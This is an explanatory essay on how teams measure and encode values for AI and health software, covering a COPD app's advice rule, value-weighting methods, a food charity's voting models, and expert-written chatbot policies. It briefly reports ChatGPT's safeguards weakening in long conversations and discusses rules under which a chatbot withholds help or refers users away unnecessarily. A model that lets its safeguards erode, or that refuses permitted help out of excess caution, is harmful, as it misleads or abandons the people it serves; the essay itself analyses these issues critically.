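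The second result looks wrong, and it depends on whether lifestyle counts. Ziegfeld and colleagues contradict themselves about this. They first list shortness of breath, lifestyle and therapy adherence as the group's top three, but later say the group left lifestyle out because it overlapped with therapy adherence. Without lifestyle, the second patient's advice is max(1, 1) = 1, and she stays at home.

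Her case also raises the question about smokers that had divided the pilot workshop. The researchers hadn't explored fairness or privacy further, and they chose not to steer the second group towards conflicts that had already come up. An app could therefore treat smokers differently without anyone having decided whether it should.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule lets a nurse see at once which contributor led to the advice, and nobody has to decide how much loneliness is worth a given amount of pain. With three contributors at five levels each, the participants also have only 15 cases to settle, whereas deciding every combination separately would mean settling 5³ = 125, too many for a group to discuss in an afternoon.

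But it can't add up moderate problems. The first patient has three, none serious enough on its own to send him to a doctor. The team could lower one threshold so that he sees a doctor, but then anyone who reached the new threshold on that contributor alone would have to see one too.

With a maximum, one contributor also can't change the meaning of another. In an earlier pilot, participants decided that a patient with moderate pain should normally take medication, but that if he hardly ever took his medicines, he should see a doctor, who could find out why. To get this result from a maximum, the team would have to either send everyone with very poor adherence to a doctor, including people with no pain, or add a special rule for the combination.

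The participants took care to show which contributor mattered most and by how much, but their ranking has no effect on the result because taking the maximum treats all three the same. The patient gets a doctor even if only the least important contributor indicates the need for one.

Adding a contributor can make the advice stricter but never milder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each contributor reaches a red level on 5% of days, independently of the others. With three contributors, the app would tell a patient to contact a professional on about 14% of days (1 − 0.95³). With ten, it would do so on about 40%. Real contributors tend to get worse together, so the increase would be smaller, but a team that kept adding them out of caution could end up sending patients to a professional for minor symptoms.

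The same property causes trouble in a pandemic. Ziegfeld and colleagues suggest that participants might then want only patients with very severe shortness of breath to see a doctor. Adding "pressure on healthcare" to the maximum can't achieve this, because an extra term can't lower the result. The team would need a second set of thresholds, so that level 4 shortness of breath might mean a doctor in normal times and medication at home during the pandemic. Someone would also have to decide when to switch between the two sets.

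Finally, the rule doesn't account for time. A patient may like managing by himself on the first day and feel abandoned by the tenth, even if his levels haven't changed. Ziegfeld and colleagues mention this kind of reversal as an open problem.

### Staff shortages

The participants refused to let a shortage of healthcare staff influence the advice, saying it shouldn't limit the care a patient receives. Many clinicians would probably agree. An app that quietly raised its thresholds whenever the local surgery was busy would be hard to defend to a patient who came to harm.

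But the refusal seems to depend partly on an assumption about the disease. Participants said shortages of staff or medication were uncommon for COPD, and one thought the situation would be entirely different for cancer. Ziegfeld and colleagues accept that the answers might change considerably if shortages arose, and advise teams to write down such assumptions. A hospital that adopted the rule without knowing the assumption might apply it where it no longer made sense.

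The decision also removed the main consideration that weighed against caution. Pressure on healthcare was one of the three values the workshop was meant to examine, but none of the contributors named in the final selection came from that value. The participants were a pharmacist, a nurse and a doctor with the disease, who all had reason to think first about the individual patient. This workshop had no GP, though the focus group did, and a GP might have argued for limiting the pressure on healthcare.

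### From the gameboard to the app

The researchers eventually want to build a "moral model", a computational part of the app that would keep its advice within the limits people accept. The workshop produced thresholds and a way of combining them, but the paper reports no version of Aerial that uses them and no test with patients. So we don't know whether following the rule would prevent flare-ups or just send more people to the doctor.

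The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know what form the workshop's results should take in a mathematical model, how to predict how much a piece of advice will change a patient's pain or stress, or how to combine patients' priorities with those of other groups, such as health insurers. The three experts came from the researchers' own networks, and another three might well have placed the chips differently. Still, the study shows that three clinicians can reach explicit decisions about an app's behaviour in one session, which most discussions of autonomy and well-being don't achieve.

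Van de Poel notes that there are no good methods yet for checking whether a finished design embodies the values its designers intended. A partial check would be fairly easy here. The team could apply the thresholds to past patients' readings, with and without taking lifestyle into account, and compare the advice with what happened to those patients. A GP could then review the patients the app would have sent to a doctor and say which ones she would have wanted to see.

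## How can priorities among values be measured?

In the COPD workshop, the clinicians judged how much each contributor mattered, but their rule did not use those judgements. A team that wants to use such judgements can ask experts for numbers or infer them from choices, and then needs a way to combine them. It can also record which value comes first in each situation, without using numbers.

### The Best-Worst Method

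*Best-Worst Method* (Rezaei, 2026) reviews a procedure that Rezaei introduced in 2015 for weighting any set of criteria, including values. An expert first picks the most important value (the "best") and the least important (the "worst"). She then rates, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme), how much more important the best is than each of the others, and how much more important each of the others is than the worst. For *n* values this takes 2*n* − 3 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Both approaches need three comparisons for three values, but for ten values the best-worst method needs 17 instead of 45.

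Suppose a nurse weighs safety, autonomy and speed for the hospital's draft replies. She picks safety as the most important and speed as the least important. She says safety is 8 times as important as speed and twice as important as autonomy, and autonomy is 3 times as important as speed. These answers are slightly inconsistent, because the last two would make safety 2 × 3 = 6 times as important as speed, not 8.

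The method finds the weights that fit them best. Call the weights *s*, *a* and *q* (for speed), and let them add up to 1. In the version from Rezaei's *Best-worst multi-criteria decision-making method* (2016), a computer makes the largest of these three errors as small as possible:

|*s* − 2*a*|, |*s* − 8*q*| and |*a* − 3*q*|.

The best solution makes all three errors equal to 1/24, or about 0.042. The weights are then 0.625 for safety, 0.292 for autonomy and 0.083 for speed. The original version compares ratios instead (*s*/*a* with 2, for example) and gives 0.640, 0.276 and 0.083. If the error were large, the team would know that the nurse had contradicted herself and could ask her to reconsider.

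The team can then rate each possible design from 0 to 10 on each value, multiply each rating by that value's weight and add up the results. An instant reply that nobody checks might get 5 for safety, 8 for autonomy and 10 for speed, for a weighted total of 6.3. A reply that a nurse checks first might get 9, 8 and 2, for a weighted total of 8.1.

Rezaei argues that people tend to underrate values when comparing them with the best one and overrate them when comparing them with the worst, so using both comparisons partly cancels the bias. He cites several empirical studies that support this. A more obvious weakness is that the scale stops at 9, so the nurse can't record that she thinks safety is a hundred times as important as speed.

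*How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design* (Van de Kaa, Rezaei and colleagues, 2019) used the method to weigh the values that affect whether people accept smart energy meters. According to IoF2020's *Which values are most important?*, the researchers asked experts to put themselves in the place of the general public. The weights, however precise they look, are therefore experts' guesses about what other people value.

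### Inferring weights from choices

Many people find it easier to choose between two cases than to say how many times more important one value is. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, and inferred weights from the answers with the Bradley-Terry model. This model gives each patient a score, the weighted sum of features such as the years of life the patient would gain. If the scores are *S*_A and *S*_B, and *P* is the probability that the participant chooses patient A, then

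ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *S*_A − *S*_B, or equivalently *P* = 1/(1 + e^−(*S*_A − *S*_B)).

If patients A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and A's chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Developers often use the same formula to train language models from human feedback.

Suppose a doctor answers 40 questions. In 20 of them, patients A and B differ only in that A would gain ten more years, and she chooses A 18 times. The odds are 18 to 2, so ten years have a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. In the other 20, the patients differ only in that A has one more child to support, and the doctor chooses A 15 times. The odds are 15 to 5, so a child has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1.

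The model can now predict a choice she hasn't made. If A would gain ten more years but B has one more child, A leads by 2.2 − 1.1 = 1.1, and the model predicts she will choose A 75% of the time. If B has two more children, the scores are equal and each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With real data, no set of weights fits every answer exactly, so a computer looks for the weights that make the observed choices most likely.

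### Priorities that depend on the situation

A self-driving car's priorities among values may need to change with the situation, so a single set of weights may not be enough. Engineers define a car's operational design domain, the conditions of road, weather and speed in which it can safely drive itself. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a value-aligned version that also specifies which values come first in which conditions, and when the car should leave the decision to someone else.

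AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, gives the example of a car that can save either time or energy. The two can be ranked for each trip without anyone having to say how many minutes a unit of energy is worth. Punctuality comes first on the way to an important meeting, and saving energy may come first on a leisure trip. Where neither clearly comes first, the car can ask the passenger or the fleet operator.

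To find priorities among values, developers start with cautious guesses about what people value. For a self-driving car, they model the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the people around it. They then use simulation to look for conflicts, which are situations where no option is clearly best for the car's goals. They show these conflicts to stakeholders, correct the model and repeat. For example, a car might pass a cyclist at a legal distance and still frighten her. If the developers show cyclists the same scene on a wet road, the cyclists may mention splashing, which the model had left out.

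A passenger can choose between saving time and saving energy, but when a dog runs into the road, the car has only a fraction of a second to swerve or brake, which is too little time to ask the passenger. Developers have to set the order of priorities for such cases in advance. Rakow and colleagues also leave open how often a car may neglect a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest rules such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance, but a car could satisfy that rule by doing so only where it made the least difference.

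### A food charity's voting models

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes what is probably the fullest early trial of measuring priorities. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, uses volunteer drivers to take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff decided by hand where each donation went, and each of them sometimes handled more than 100 donations a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

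The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The researchers worked with these participants over a year and paid them $10 an hour. They had used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, the area's poverty rate and the number of weeks since an organisation's last donation.

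Each participant first saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair. The researchers fitted a model to these choices. It resembled the Bradley-Terry model but used a bell curve to turn score differences into probabilities. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the first model. Finally, participants saw how both models scored the same cases and, without knowing which was which, picked the one that better represented their views. Of the 15 who reached this stage, ten picked the model fitted to their choices and five picked the rules they had written.

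For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With *m* organisations, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and so on down to 0. All but one participant thought that how much a vote counts should depend on the person's role. The shares of the vote they suggested averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors, and the researchers used these averages.

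Here is an invented vote between a pantry, a school club and a shelter, in which everyone in a group agrees:

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Pantry | School club | Shelter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, club, shelter | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | Shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | Club, shelter, pantry | 0 | 38 | 19 |
| Donors | 11 | Club, shelter, pantry | 0 | 22 | 11 |
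| Total | 100 | | 92 | 130 | 78 |

The club wins because nobody ranks it last. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46 votes.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and robust to errors in the models. But its result can depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose a second pantry is added, and everyone ranks it just below the first. First place is now worth 3 points, so the first pantry beats the club by 192 points to 184, although nobody has changed how they rank those two against each other.

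### What the charity learned

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its recommendations with the staff's decisions. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

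These are good results, but they come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints staff faced. The comparison also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. Random allocation spread donations still more evenly, though it didn't favour poorer areas. A programmer's own rule giving points for poverty, short trips and a long wait might have done as well, but nobody tested one.

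The trial gives better evidence about what people learned from building the models. Staff discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied. All participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food.

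The software shows staff the top twelve organisations and how each group ranked them, and staff make the final decision. When the paper appeared, the researchers were planning to deploy the software and to include the organisations' clients, none of whom had taken part.

### Do values trade off at fixed rates?

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one value make up for a loss in any other. With the nurse's weights, 7.5 extra points for speed make up for one lost point for safety. She never agreed to that exchange, and she might refuse it if the lost point meant that someone with chest pain had to wait. The strictest-advice rule from the COPD workshop prevents such exchanges. A team could also set a minimum for safety and use the weights only to compare designs that meet it.

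Values can also depend on each other. A draft that lists every treatment option in medical jargon doesn't do much for a patient's autonomy, and neither does a clear draft that leaves most of them out. Rezaei describes an extension for this, in which experts also say which pairs of criteria reinforce or duplicate each other. If *x* is how complete the draft is and *y* how clear, both from 0 to 1, the team might use

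score = 0.2*x* + 0.2*y* + 0.6 min(*x*, *y*).

A complete but incomprehensible draft then scores 0.2, while one that is half complete and half clear scores 0.5. A plain average would give both 0.5. The extension requires more questions, and Rezaei warns that experts may interpret "interaction" differently.

Even a single factor may not affect people's preferences at a constant rate. The models fitted to the charity's participants were linear, so their scores could only rise or fall steadily as an organisation's size increased, which meant they couldn't represent a preference for mid-sized organisations. A handwritten rule could represent it by giving those organisations the most points.

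### Are people's choices stable?

With most of these methods, researchers question each person once and assume that the answers would be the same next week. Boerstler and colleagues tested this assumption by asking online participants to make 60 choices about which patient should receive a kidney, in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They kept repeating six of the choices, with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, they analysed responses from 52 people who had each answered at least 300 questions.

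Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three easy choices, where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. The rate for the controversial choices is fairly high, since the measure can't exceed 50% even for someone who answers at random. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six consistently.

Close calls explain participants' inconsistent answers better than haste does. A participant's answers were less stable when her own weights gave the two patients closer scores (the correlation between score difference and stability was 0.43). The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, though the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same answers. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice.

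They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often two models would choose the same patient across all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed about 80% of the time, compared with about 73% for models of different people. Some disagreement is inevitable with so few answers per session, so the researchers repeated the test with simulated answers that followed a fixed rule perfectly. Those models agreed 89% of the time. A hospital that based its software on one doctor's answers might therefore get noticeably different software if it questioned her again on another day. However, the participants weren't doctors, and people who make such decisions for a living may answer more consistently.

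Stable answers matter even more if a team tries to save experts' time with active learning, in which software selects the questions whose answers should be most informative. These questions are often close calls, on which people's answers are least reliable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises teams to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using active learning. As a simple precaution, teams can repeat some questions on another day and treat any pair on which an expert changes her mind as a tie for a person to decide.

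### What a weight leaves out

Ziegfeld and colleagues object that many methods for ranking values reveal little about the reasons behind a judgement. For example, someone might put a large weight on travel time to spare volunteers long trips, save fuel or keep the food fresh. Buying a refrigerated van would give the charity a reason to reduce that weight only if the concern was freshness.

Lee and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards, which revealed reasoning that the weights could not show. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, but when she had to write a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter at all. A man from a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rule over the fitted model because he believed that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. A team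 that chose models only by predictive accuracy would have overruled him, since his rule predicted 76% of his answers on new pairs and the fitted model predicted 90%.

How researchers ask about priorities can also change the answers they get. One staff member thought about daily operations and favoured short trips when she chose between pairs of options, but favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She chose to use the model fitted to her pairwise choices because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice, though she liked using the model based on her rule to push herself to think beyond operations. If the charity found more drivers, it would have good reason to ask her again.

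## How do experts write the rules for a language model?

The food charity's software could rank recipient organisations by weighting the same eight factors for each one. A chatbot that answers questions about law or mental health has no such list of factors, because nobody knows in advance what people will type. Developers therefore write a model policy, a set of plain-language rules and guidelines for how the model should behave. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. A lawyer or therapist can read and correct a policy like this without learning to program.

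### How a policy reaches a model

Suppose the hospital's nurses write a rule for a chatbot that talks to patients: if someone mentions chest pain, the chatbot must tell them to call an ambulance before it asks anything else. The engineers can apply this rule in three ways.

The quickest way to give the model a rule is to put it in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The nurses can then change a word and see the effect in the next answer. But this doesn't change the model itself, so the rule no longer applies when somebody runs the model without those instructions. The model may also overlook one rule in a long list.

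The engineers can also give the rule to the annotators who compare answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The annotators then prefer answers that mention the ambulance first, and training makes such answers more common. Training uses only the annotators' choices, not the rule itself, so the model learns the rule as the annotators interpreted it.

Finally, the engineers can use the written rule in training. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model replaces the annotators in judging answers against the written principles, and the developers train on its judgements. OpenAI uses the Model Spec as a guide for people working on human feedback and as material for the model to learn from.

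Badly written rules cause problems whichever method the engineers choose. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models misinterpreted vague rules and in which conflicting rules made the training signal noisy. If the hospital's policy also has a rule against alarming patients, a nurse knows that chest pain comes first, but the model may get the priority wrong unless the policy states it.

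### Nineteen workshops with OpenAI

From January to April 2024, OpenAI and a few outside researchers, including members of the PolicyPad team, held 19 online workshops with nine mental-health clinicians to write rules for answering users' messages about mental health. All nine clinicians worked in the United States, and eight had doctorates in clinical psychology. In the earlier weeks they mostly sorted example messages into labelled categories and discussed when to merge or split the categories. Later they mostly edited, combined and voted on proposed rules in a shared spreadsheet.

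Feng and colleagues drew four observations from the workshops. The most serious was that the clinicians never saw how their rules affected a model's behavior. For example, a therapist can sometimes help a client by playing down a feeling, but the clinicians doubted that a model could tell when, so they wrote a rule against it. They had no model that followed the rule, so they couldn't check whether it worked or whether it made the model treat every bad day as a crisis. One of them warned that a rule that looks good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The clinicians could have experimented with a public chatbot, but the researchers saw nobody do so.

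The clinicians also spent a lot of time on wording, which can change what a rule requires. For example, the group might have to decide whether a model "may" or "must" give the number of a crisis line. The facilitators thought a language model could tidy up the wording later, which is probably true for category labels but not for choices like this one.

Example conversations led to richer discussion and more useful rules. After reading a message about dark thoughts, one clinician wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and who was there to help. Another suggested asking the person to rate how safe they felt from 0 to 10. A third wanted to know what the person could afford, so the model could suggest a suitable service.

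Fourth, all the clinicians enjoyed working together in real time and found it productive. They usually settled disagreements quickly, perhaps because they shared a professional view or were being polite. When Feng and colleagues later tested their own tool, they noticed that participants rarely challenged one another, and thought diplomacy might be the reason.

### Drafting and testing in the same place

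The researchers showed the clinicians early versions of PolicyPad in the last three workshops and revised it after each one. In the finished tool, a group writes its policy in a shared document. Each expert also has a private panel beside the document for talking to a model whose system prompt contains the current policy. The model is Meta's Llama 3.3, which the researchers chose because it performs much like popular chatbots but has no detailed policy trained into it.

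The group works in a loop:

1. The experts read a few scenarios, which are realistic conversations between a user and a chatbot.
2. They agree on standards for the policy itself, for example that each rule makes clear when it applies.
3. They draft rules together.
4. Each expert regenerates the model's answers under the new rules, or continues a conversation to see whether the rules hold up.
5. They flag bad answers, discuss them and revise the rules.

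When the group saves a version, the tool updates the answers to all the scenarios, and a second language model points out standards that the policy may not meet. The experts can also rewrite an answer the way they want it, and the second model suggests a rule that would produce something similar. If a nurse deleted three sentences of sympathy above the ambulance number, the model might suggest a rule to give the number first in an emergency.

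### The trial with therapists and lawyers

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental-health experts had also attended the OpenAI workshops. Each group wrote two parts of a policy, one about conversational tone and one about "guardrails", the firm limits on what the model may do. Groups had 25 minutes for each part, and used PolicyPad for one and a simpler editor for the other. The simpler editor had the same model in a side panel, but lacked PolicyPad's built-in scenarios, check against standards and suggested rules.

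The experts then rated policies written by another group in their field. Policies from both tools scored 4 out of 5 for covering important considerations and 4 out of 5 for how much the raters agreed with them.

The groups wrote more new rules with PolicyPad than with the simpler editor. To identify new rules, the researchers compared each one with OpenAI's Model Spec of April 2025, Anthropic's constitution of 2023 and the principles from an earlier study of lawyers. A language model, GPT-4.1, checked each rule under three definitions of novelty, and two of the researchers judged the rules that passed all three. They counted 40 new rules from PolicyPad, or 51.9% of those written with it, and 10 from the simpler editor, or 18.2%. These percentages imply totals of about 77 rules with PolicyPad and 55 without it.

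Many of the new rules were about when to send the user to a human. One mental-health group wanted the model to offer empathy and reassurance but defer to a therapist once treatments such as exposure therapy came up. A legal group wanted it to answer "what can I do" questions and leave "what should I do" questions to a lawyer.

Other new rules set out procedures. One group wanted the model to respond to a crisis by giving the helpline number with little other text. For conversations that weren't high-risk, two groups recommended motivational interviewing, a technique therapists use to help people find their own reasons to change. Several groups wanted the model to ask for more information before it helped. One legal group would make users state their jurisdiction before getting a full answer, and another would have the model withhold help if it couldn't find out essentials such as the date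 and place of an offence.

Therapists considered empathy essential, whereas lawyers thought it undesirable in legal answers, so a single rule about tone would be wrong for one of the professions. Some lawyers also questioned whether their profession's ethical rules should apply to software at all. One pointed out that under those rules, the model couldn't even begin to suggest answers.

### From a legal question to a rule

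The earlier study of lawyers, *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024), started from cases. The researchers collected 33 questions from a Reddit forum for legal advice and from an attorney's practice. In August 2023, they held seven online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practising attorneys. Each expert chose two to four questions and decided how a model should respond. The researchers offered seven kinds of response, from a content warning to recommending an action. The experts also wrote down what their choice depended on, then discussed it with the others.

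In one question, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The games are free, but players can pay for extras. The company also shows advertisements, and it collects and sells user data.

The companion paper *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists what the lawyers wanted to know first: whether the game operates in states with privacy laws, what data the company collects, whether its advertisers also collect data, what the terms of service say, and whether any of the players are children. Each of these is a "dimension", a feature of the case that can change which answer is appropriate. If children play, a US law on children's online privacy may apply, and an answer that omits it could badly mislead the owner.

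Across all the cases, Cheong and colleagues identified 25 dimensions in four groups. Some concern the user, such as where they live and whether they can realistically get a lawyer. Others concern the facts and law behind the question, the model's abilities, or the effects of the answer on the user and other people.

Knowing that children matter doesn't settle what the model should do about them, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how the dimensions should change the model's answer. They do report that many of the lawyers relied on a distinction between legal information and legal opinion. Lawyers often analyse a problem by identifying the issue, stating the rule, applying it to the facts and drawing a conclusion. The first two steps are mostly information, while the last two are closer to opinion, and US states restrict who may give legal advice. The model could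 therefore tell the owner that a children's privacy law exists, but not that he is breaking it. It also shouldn't predict whether he would win in court, or weigh the risk of a fine against his advertising income.

A rule based on this discussion might read: "If a business asks about its users' data, name the privacy laws that may apply and ask whether children use the product. Don't say whether the business is complying."

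The team could then test the rule on variations of the case. *Case Repositories* describes how GPT-4 can write these by changing one dimension at a time. In its three variations of the game question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data only for themselves, or collect data and share it with the company. Under the draft rule, the model could give the same answer to all three. If a lawyer thought the owner in the third variation should be told about laws on data received from others, the rule would need another clause. The paper also proposes asking members of the public to rate the answers, but reports no ratings.

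The rule about "can" and "should" questions might fail on the original case. The owner asks what his strategy *should* include, so a model that applied the rule literally would send him to a lawyer, even though a list of relevant laws is information. A better model might give him the list despite his phrasing, but the group would have to test the rule to find out.

Even lawyers can't always separate information from opinion. In a 1966 Connecticut case, a court decided that a booklet about trusts and tax went beyond information and gave opinion.

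Asking the user for more facts can also do harm. The lawyers liked the idea of a model asking follow-up questions, as an attorney does at a first meeting. But conversations with a chatbot typically lack the legal protection of conversations with an attorney, and a court can order the company to hand them over. If a model asks about an offence before warning the user of this, the user's answer may amount to a confession. Some of the legal groups in the PolicyPad trial wrote rules about both confidentiality and missing facts, and the order in which a model follows them matters.

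The lawyers in the earlier workshops disagreed about whether a model should recommend actions. Cheong and colleagues recorded a few votes in favor, although Feng and colleagues write that the experts were unanimously against it.

### Voting on cases before rules

Experts who argue about a rule may still agree about every case it covers. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps groups find out whether they do. Members vote on whether something should be allowed in a particular case, regardless of the current rules, and discuss their reasons. They then write or revise rules to fit what they agreed on.

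Suppose two lawyers disagree about the rule "don't give legal opinions". If both would accept an answer that names the children's privacy law, they disagree only about the wording and could add that answer to the rule as an example. If one would reject it, they disagree about what the model should do, and rewording the rule won't resolve that.

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft with students in two university courses, who used it to write rules about using generative AI in their coursework. These students agreed more and supported their rules more strongly than students whose software didn't guide them in using cases. The courses adopted the rules after some revision. These results are encouraging, but the students were writing rules for themselves and knew the cases from their own work. Lawyers who write rules for a chatbot decide what other people will be told, so their agreement is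 weaker evidence that the rules suit those people.

### Do the rules change behaviour as intended?

The experts in the PolicyPad trial thought their rules worked. They checked for problems such as judgemental language, missing disclaimers and failures to ask for necessary facts, and saw clear improvements. One lawyer said she could see everything her group had discussed in the model's answers.

Only the experts who wrote the rules tested them, and they knew what they hoped to see. They also did much of their testing on the scenarios that had prompted the rules, so a rule could work in those conversations and fail in others.

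In a stricter test, researchers would set some scenarios aside before the experts started. They would then generate answers to those scenarios with and without each rule, and show both to other experts without saying which was which. These experts would judge separately whether each answer followed the rule and whether it was good, because a model can follow a bad rule perfectly. For example, a rule might require the model to ask for a user's jurisdiction before helping. If a tenant writes that her landlord is changing the locks right now, she may give up before the model gives her any help.

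A rule that passed this test could still work differently in a finished product. The trial used one model and applied the policy only through the system prompt. The same rule might have a stronger or weaker effect if annotators used it, or if developers trained another model on it. Feng and colleagues describe the policies as rough prototypes for others to finish. They suggest holding such sessions after a model's basic safety training but before developers spend heavily on training it to follow a particular policy.

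### Is a new rule a better rule?

Novelty is reasonable to measure because companies consult experts partly to hear ideas the companies haven't thought of, but it isn't a measure of quality. The experts who rated the policies scored those from the two tools equally, so they didn't find that the extra new rules made the policies noticeably better.

The comparison also wasn't entirely even. Groups using PolicyPad could see whole conversations. With the simpler editor, they got only the users' first messages, in a separate document, and only if they asked. Groups also had more time with the material when they used PolicyPad, because they spent 15 minutes learning to use it, compared with five for the simpler editor. The experts accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested, including some they thought weren't quite right, so a language model probably worded some of the rules that the study counts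 as the experts' own.

Judging whether a rule was new was difficult. Before discussing their differences, the two researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Companies also keep revising their policies, so a rule that was new compared with documents from 2023 and April 2025 may not be new now.

One of the new rules may be harmful. A mental-health group wanted the model to explain early on when it would break confidentiality, as therapists do. A therapist's conversations are private with a few exceptions, such as when a client is in danger, but a conversation with a chatbot generally has no such protection. A user who heard about the exceptions might assume everything else was private. It would be safer for the model to tell users that the conversation isn't confidential.

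Experts also have a personal stake in some rules. A rule that sends users to a lawyer protects users from bad advice, but it also protects lawyers' work. Feng and colleagues see this personal stake as partly an advantage, since therapists who fear being replaced can write rules that stop a model from imitating them. But a user who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with a careful answer than a referral. Cheong and colleagues note that critics already blame restrictions on who may give legal advice for making affordable help harder to get.

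The lawyers' caution has some support. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK read legal advice written by lawyers and by a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice, and the result held in a second experiment. If people act on a model's advice, its mistakes can do them a good deal of harm. This is a reason to insist on accurate answers, but it doesn't show that a referral is better than an accurate answer.

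### What companies disclose

Leading developers regularly ask outside experts to test their models before release. Feng and colleagues found little documentation of outside experts working on the policies themselves. Their account of the 2024 workshops is a partial exception, but they don't report which of the clinicians' rules, if any, OpenAI adopted. OpenAI also funded the legal workshops through the Democratic Inputs to AI grant programme. It has since asked clinicians to rate its models' answers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought the public's views on their policies. Neither activity shows what experts contributed to a particular rule.

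A company could publish each rule with the experts' original proposal, any objections, and the test results. A therapist could then see whether the company changed a rule because it failed in testing or because it was inconvenient.

Professional bodies could also write rules uninvited. Feng and colleagues suggest that the American Psychological Association and similar organisations hold drafting sessions at their conferences, perhaps with developers. If such a body published its own rules, anyone could compare them with a company's policy and ask about the differences.

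## How do expert answers and ratings change a language model?

A rule like "give the helpline number with little other text" doesn't show a model what a good reply sounds like. Experts can help by writing replies, comparing or rating the model's replies, or listing what a good reply contains. They can also review the definitions that a company's staff work from. Developers use each kind of input differently, and none conveys everything the expert knows.

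### Four kinds of expert input

Suppose a nurse writes the reply she would send to a patient who mentions chest pain. Developers can train the model to imitate it by making her words more probable. Training reduces the sum of −ln *p* over the whole reply, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each next word. A word with a 50% chance adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a 1% chance adds 4.6. An unlikely greeting therefore counts as much as an equally unlikely dose, and nothing in the example indicates which of the two matters. The example also includes only one good reply and no bad ones.

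Comparisons and ratings take less of the nurse's time, because she only has to read. They also let her reject bad replies. But a comparison records only which reply she preferred, so a choice between two dangerous replies looks the same as a choice between two good ones. A rating can record that both were dangerous, though two nurses may mean different things by 3 out of 5. Neither method records her reasons, and training on them can only favour replies that the model already produces at least occasionally.

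A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading a reply. It records more of the experts' reasons than a rating alone does. Once experts have written it, a language model can do the grading, and developers can use the grades as rewards in training. But the grade won't reflect anything the experts didn't think to write down.

Experts who review definitions may produce no training examples. A psychiatrist might point out that a company's description of mania would also fit someone who has just fallen in love. If the company corrects the description, the change affects every conversation it labels afterwards, so an hour of her time may matter more than a hundred ratings. The company can also ignore her, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

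### OpenAI's mental-health update

OpenAI has used all four. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The model might suggest a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. On 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process behind the update:

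1. Map the types of potential harm.
2. Begin measuring them with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside mental-health and safety experts.
4. Train the model further and change the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat where necessary.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what sensitive conversations look like and how the model should and shouldn't respond. They covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For example, if a user says she prefers talking to AI over real people, the model should be friendly but encourage her to keep up her human relationships. OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance.

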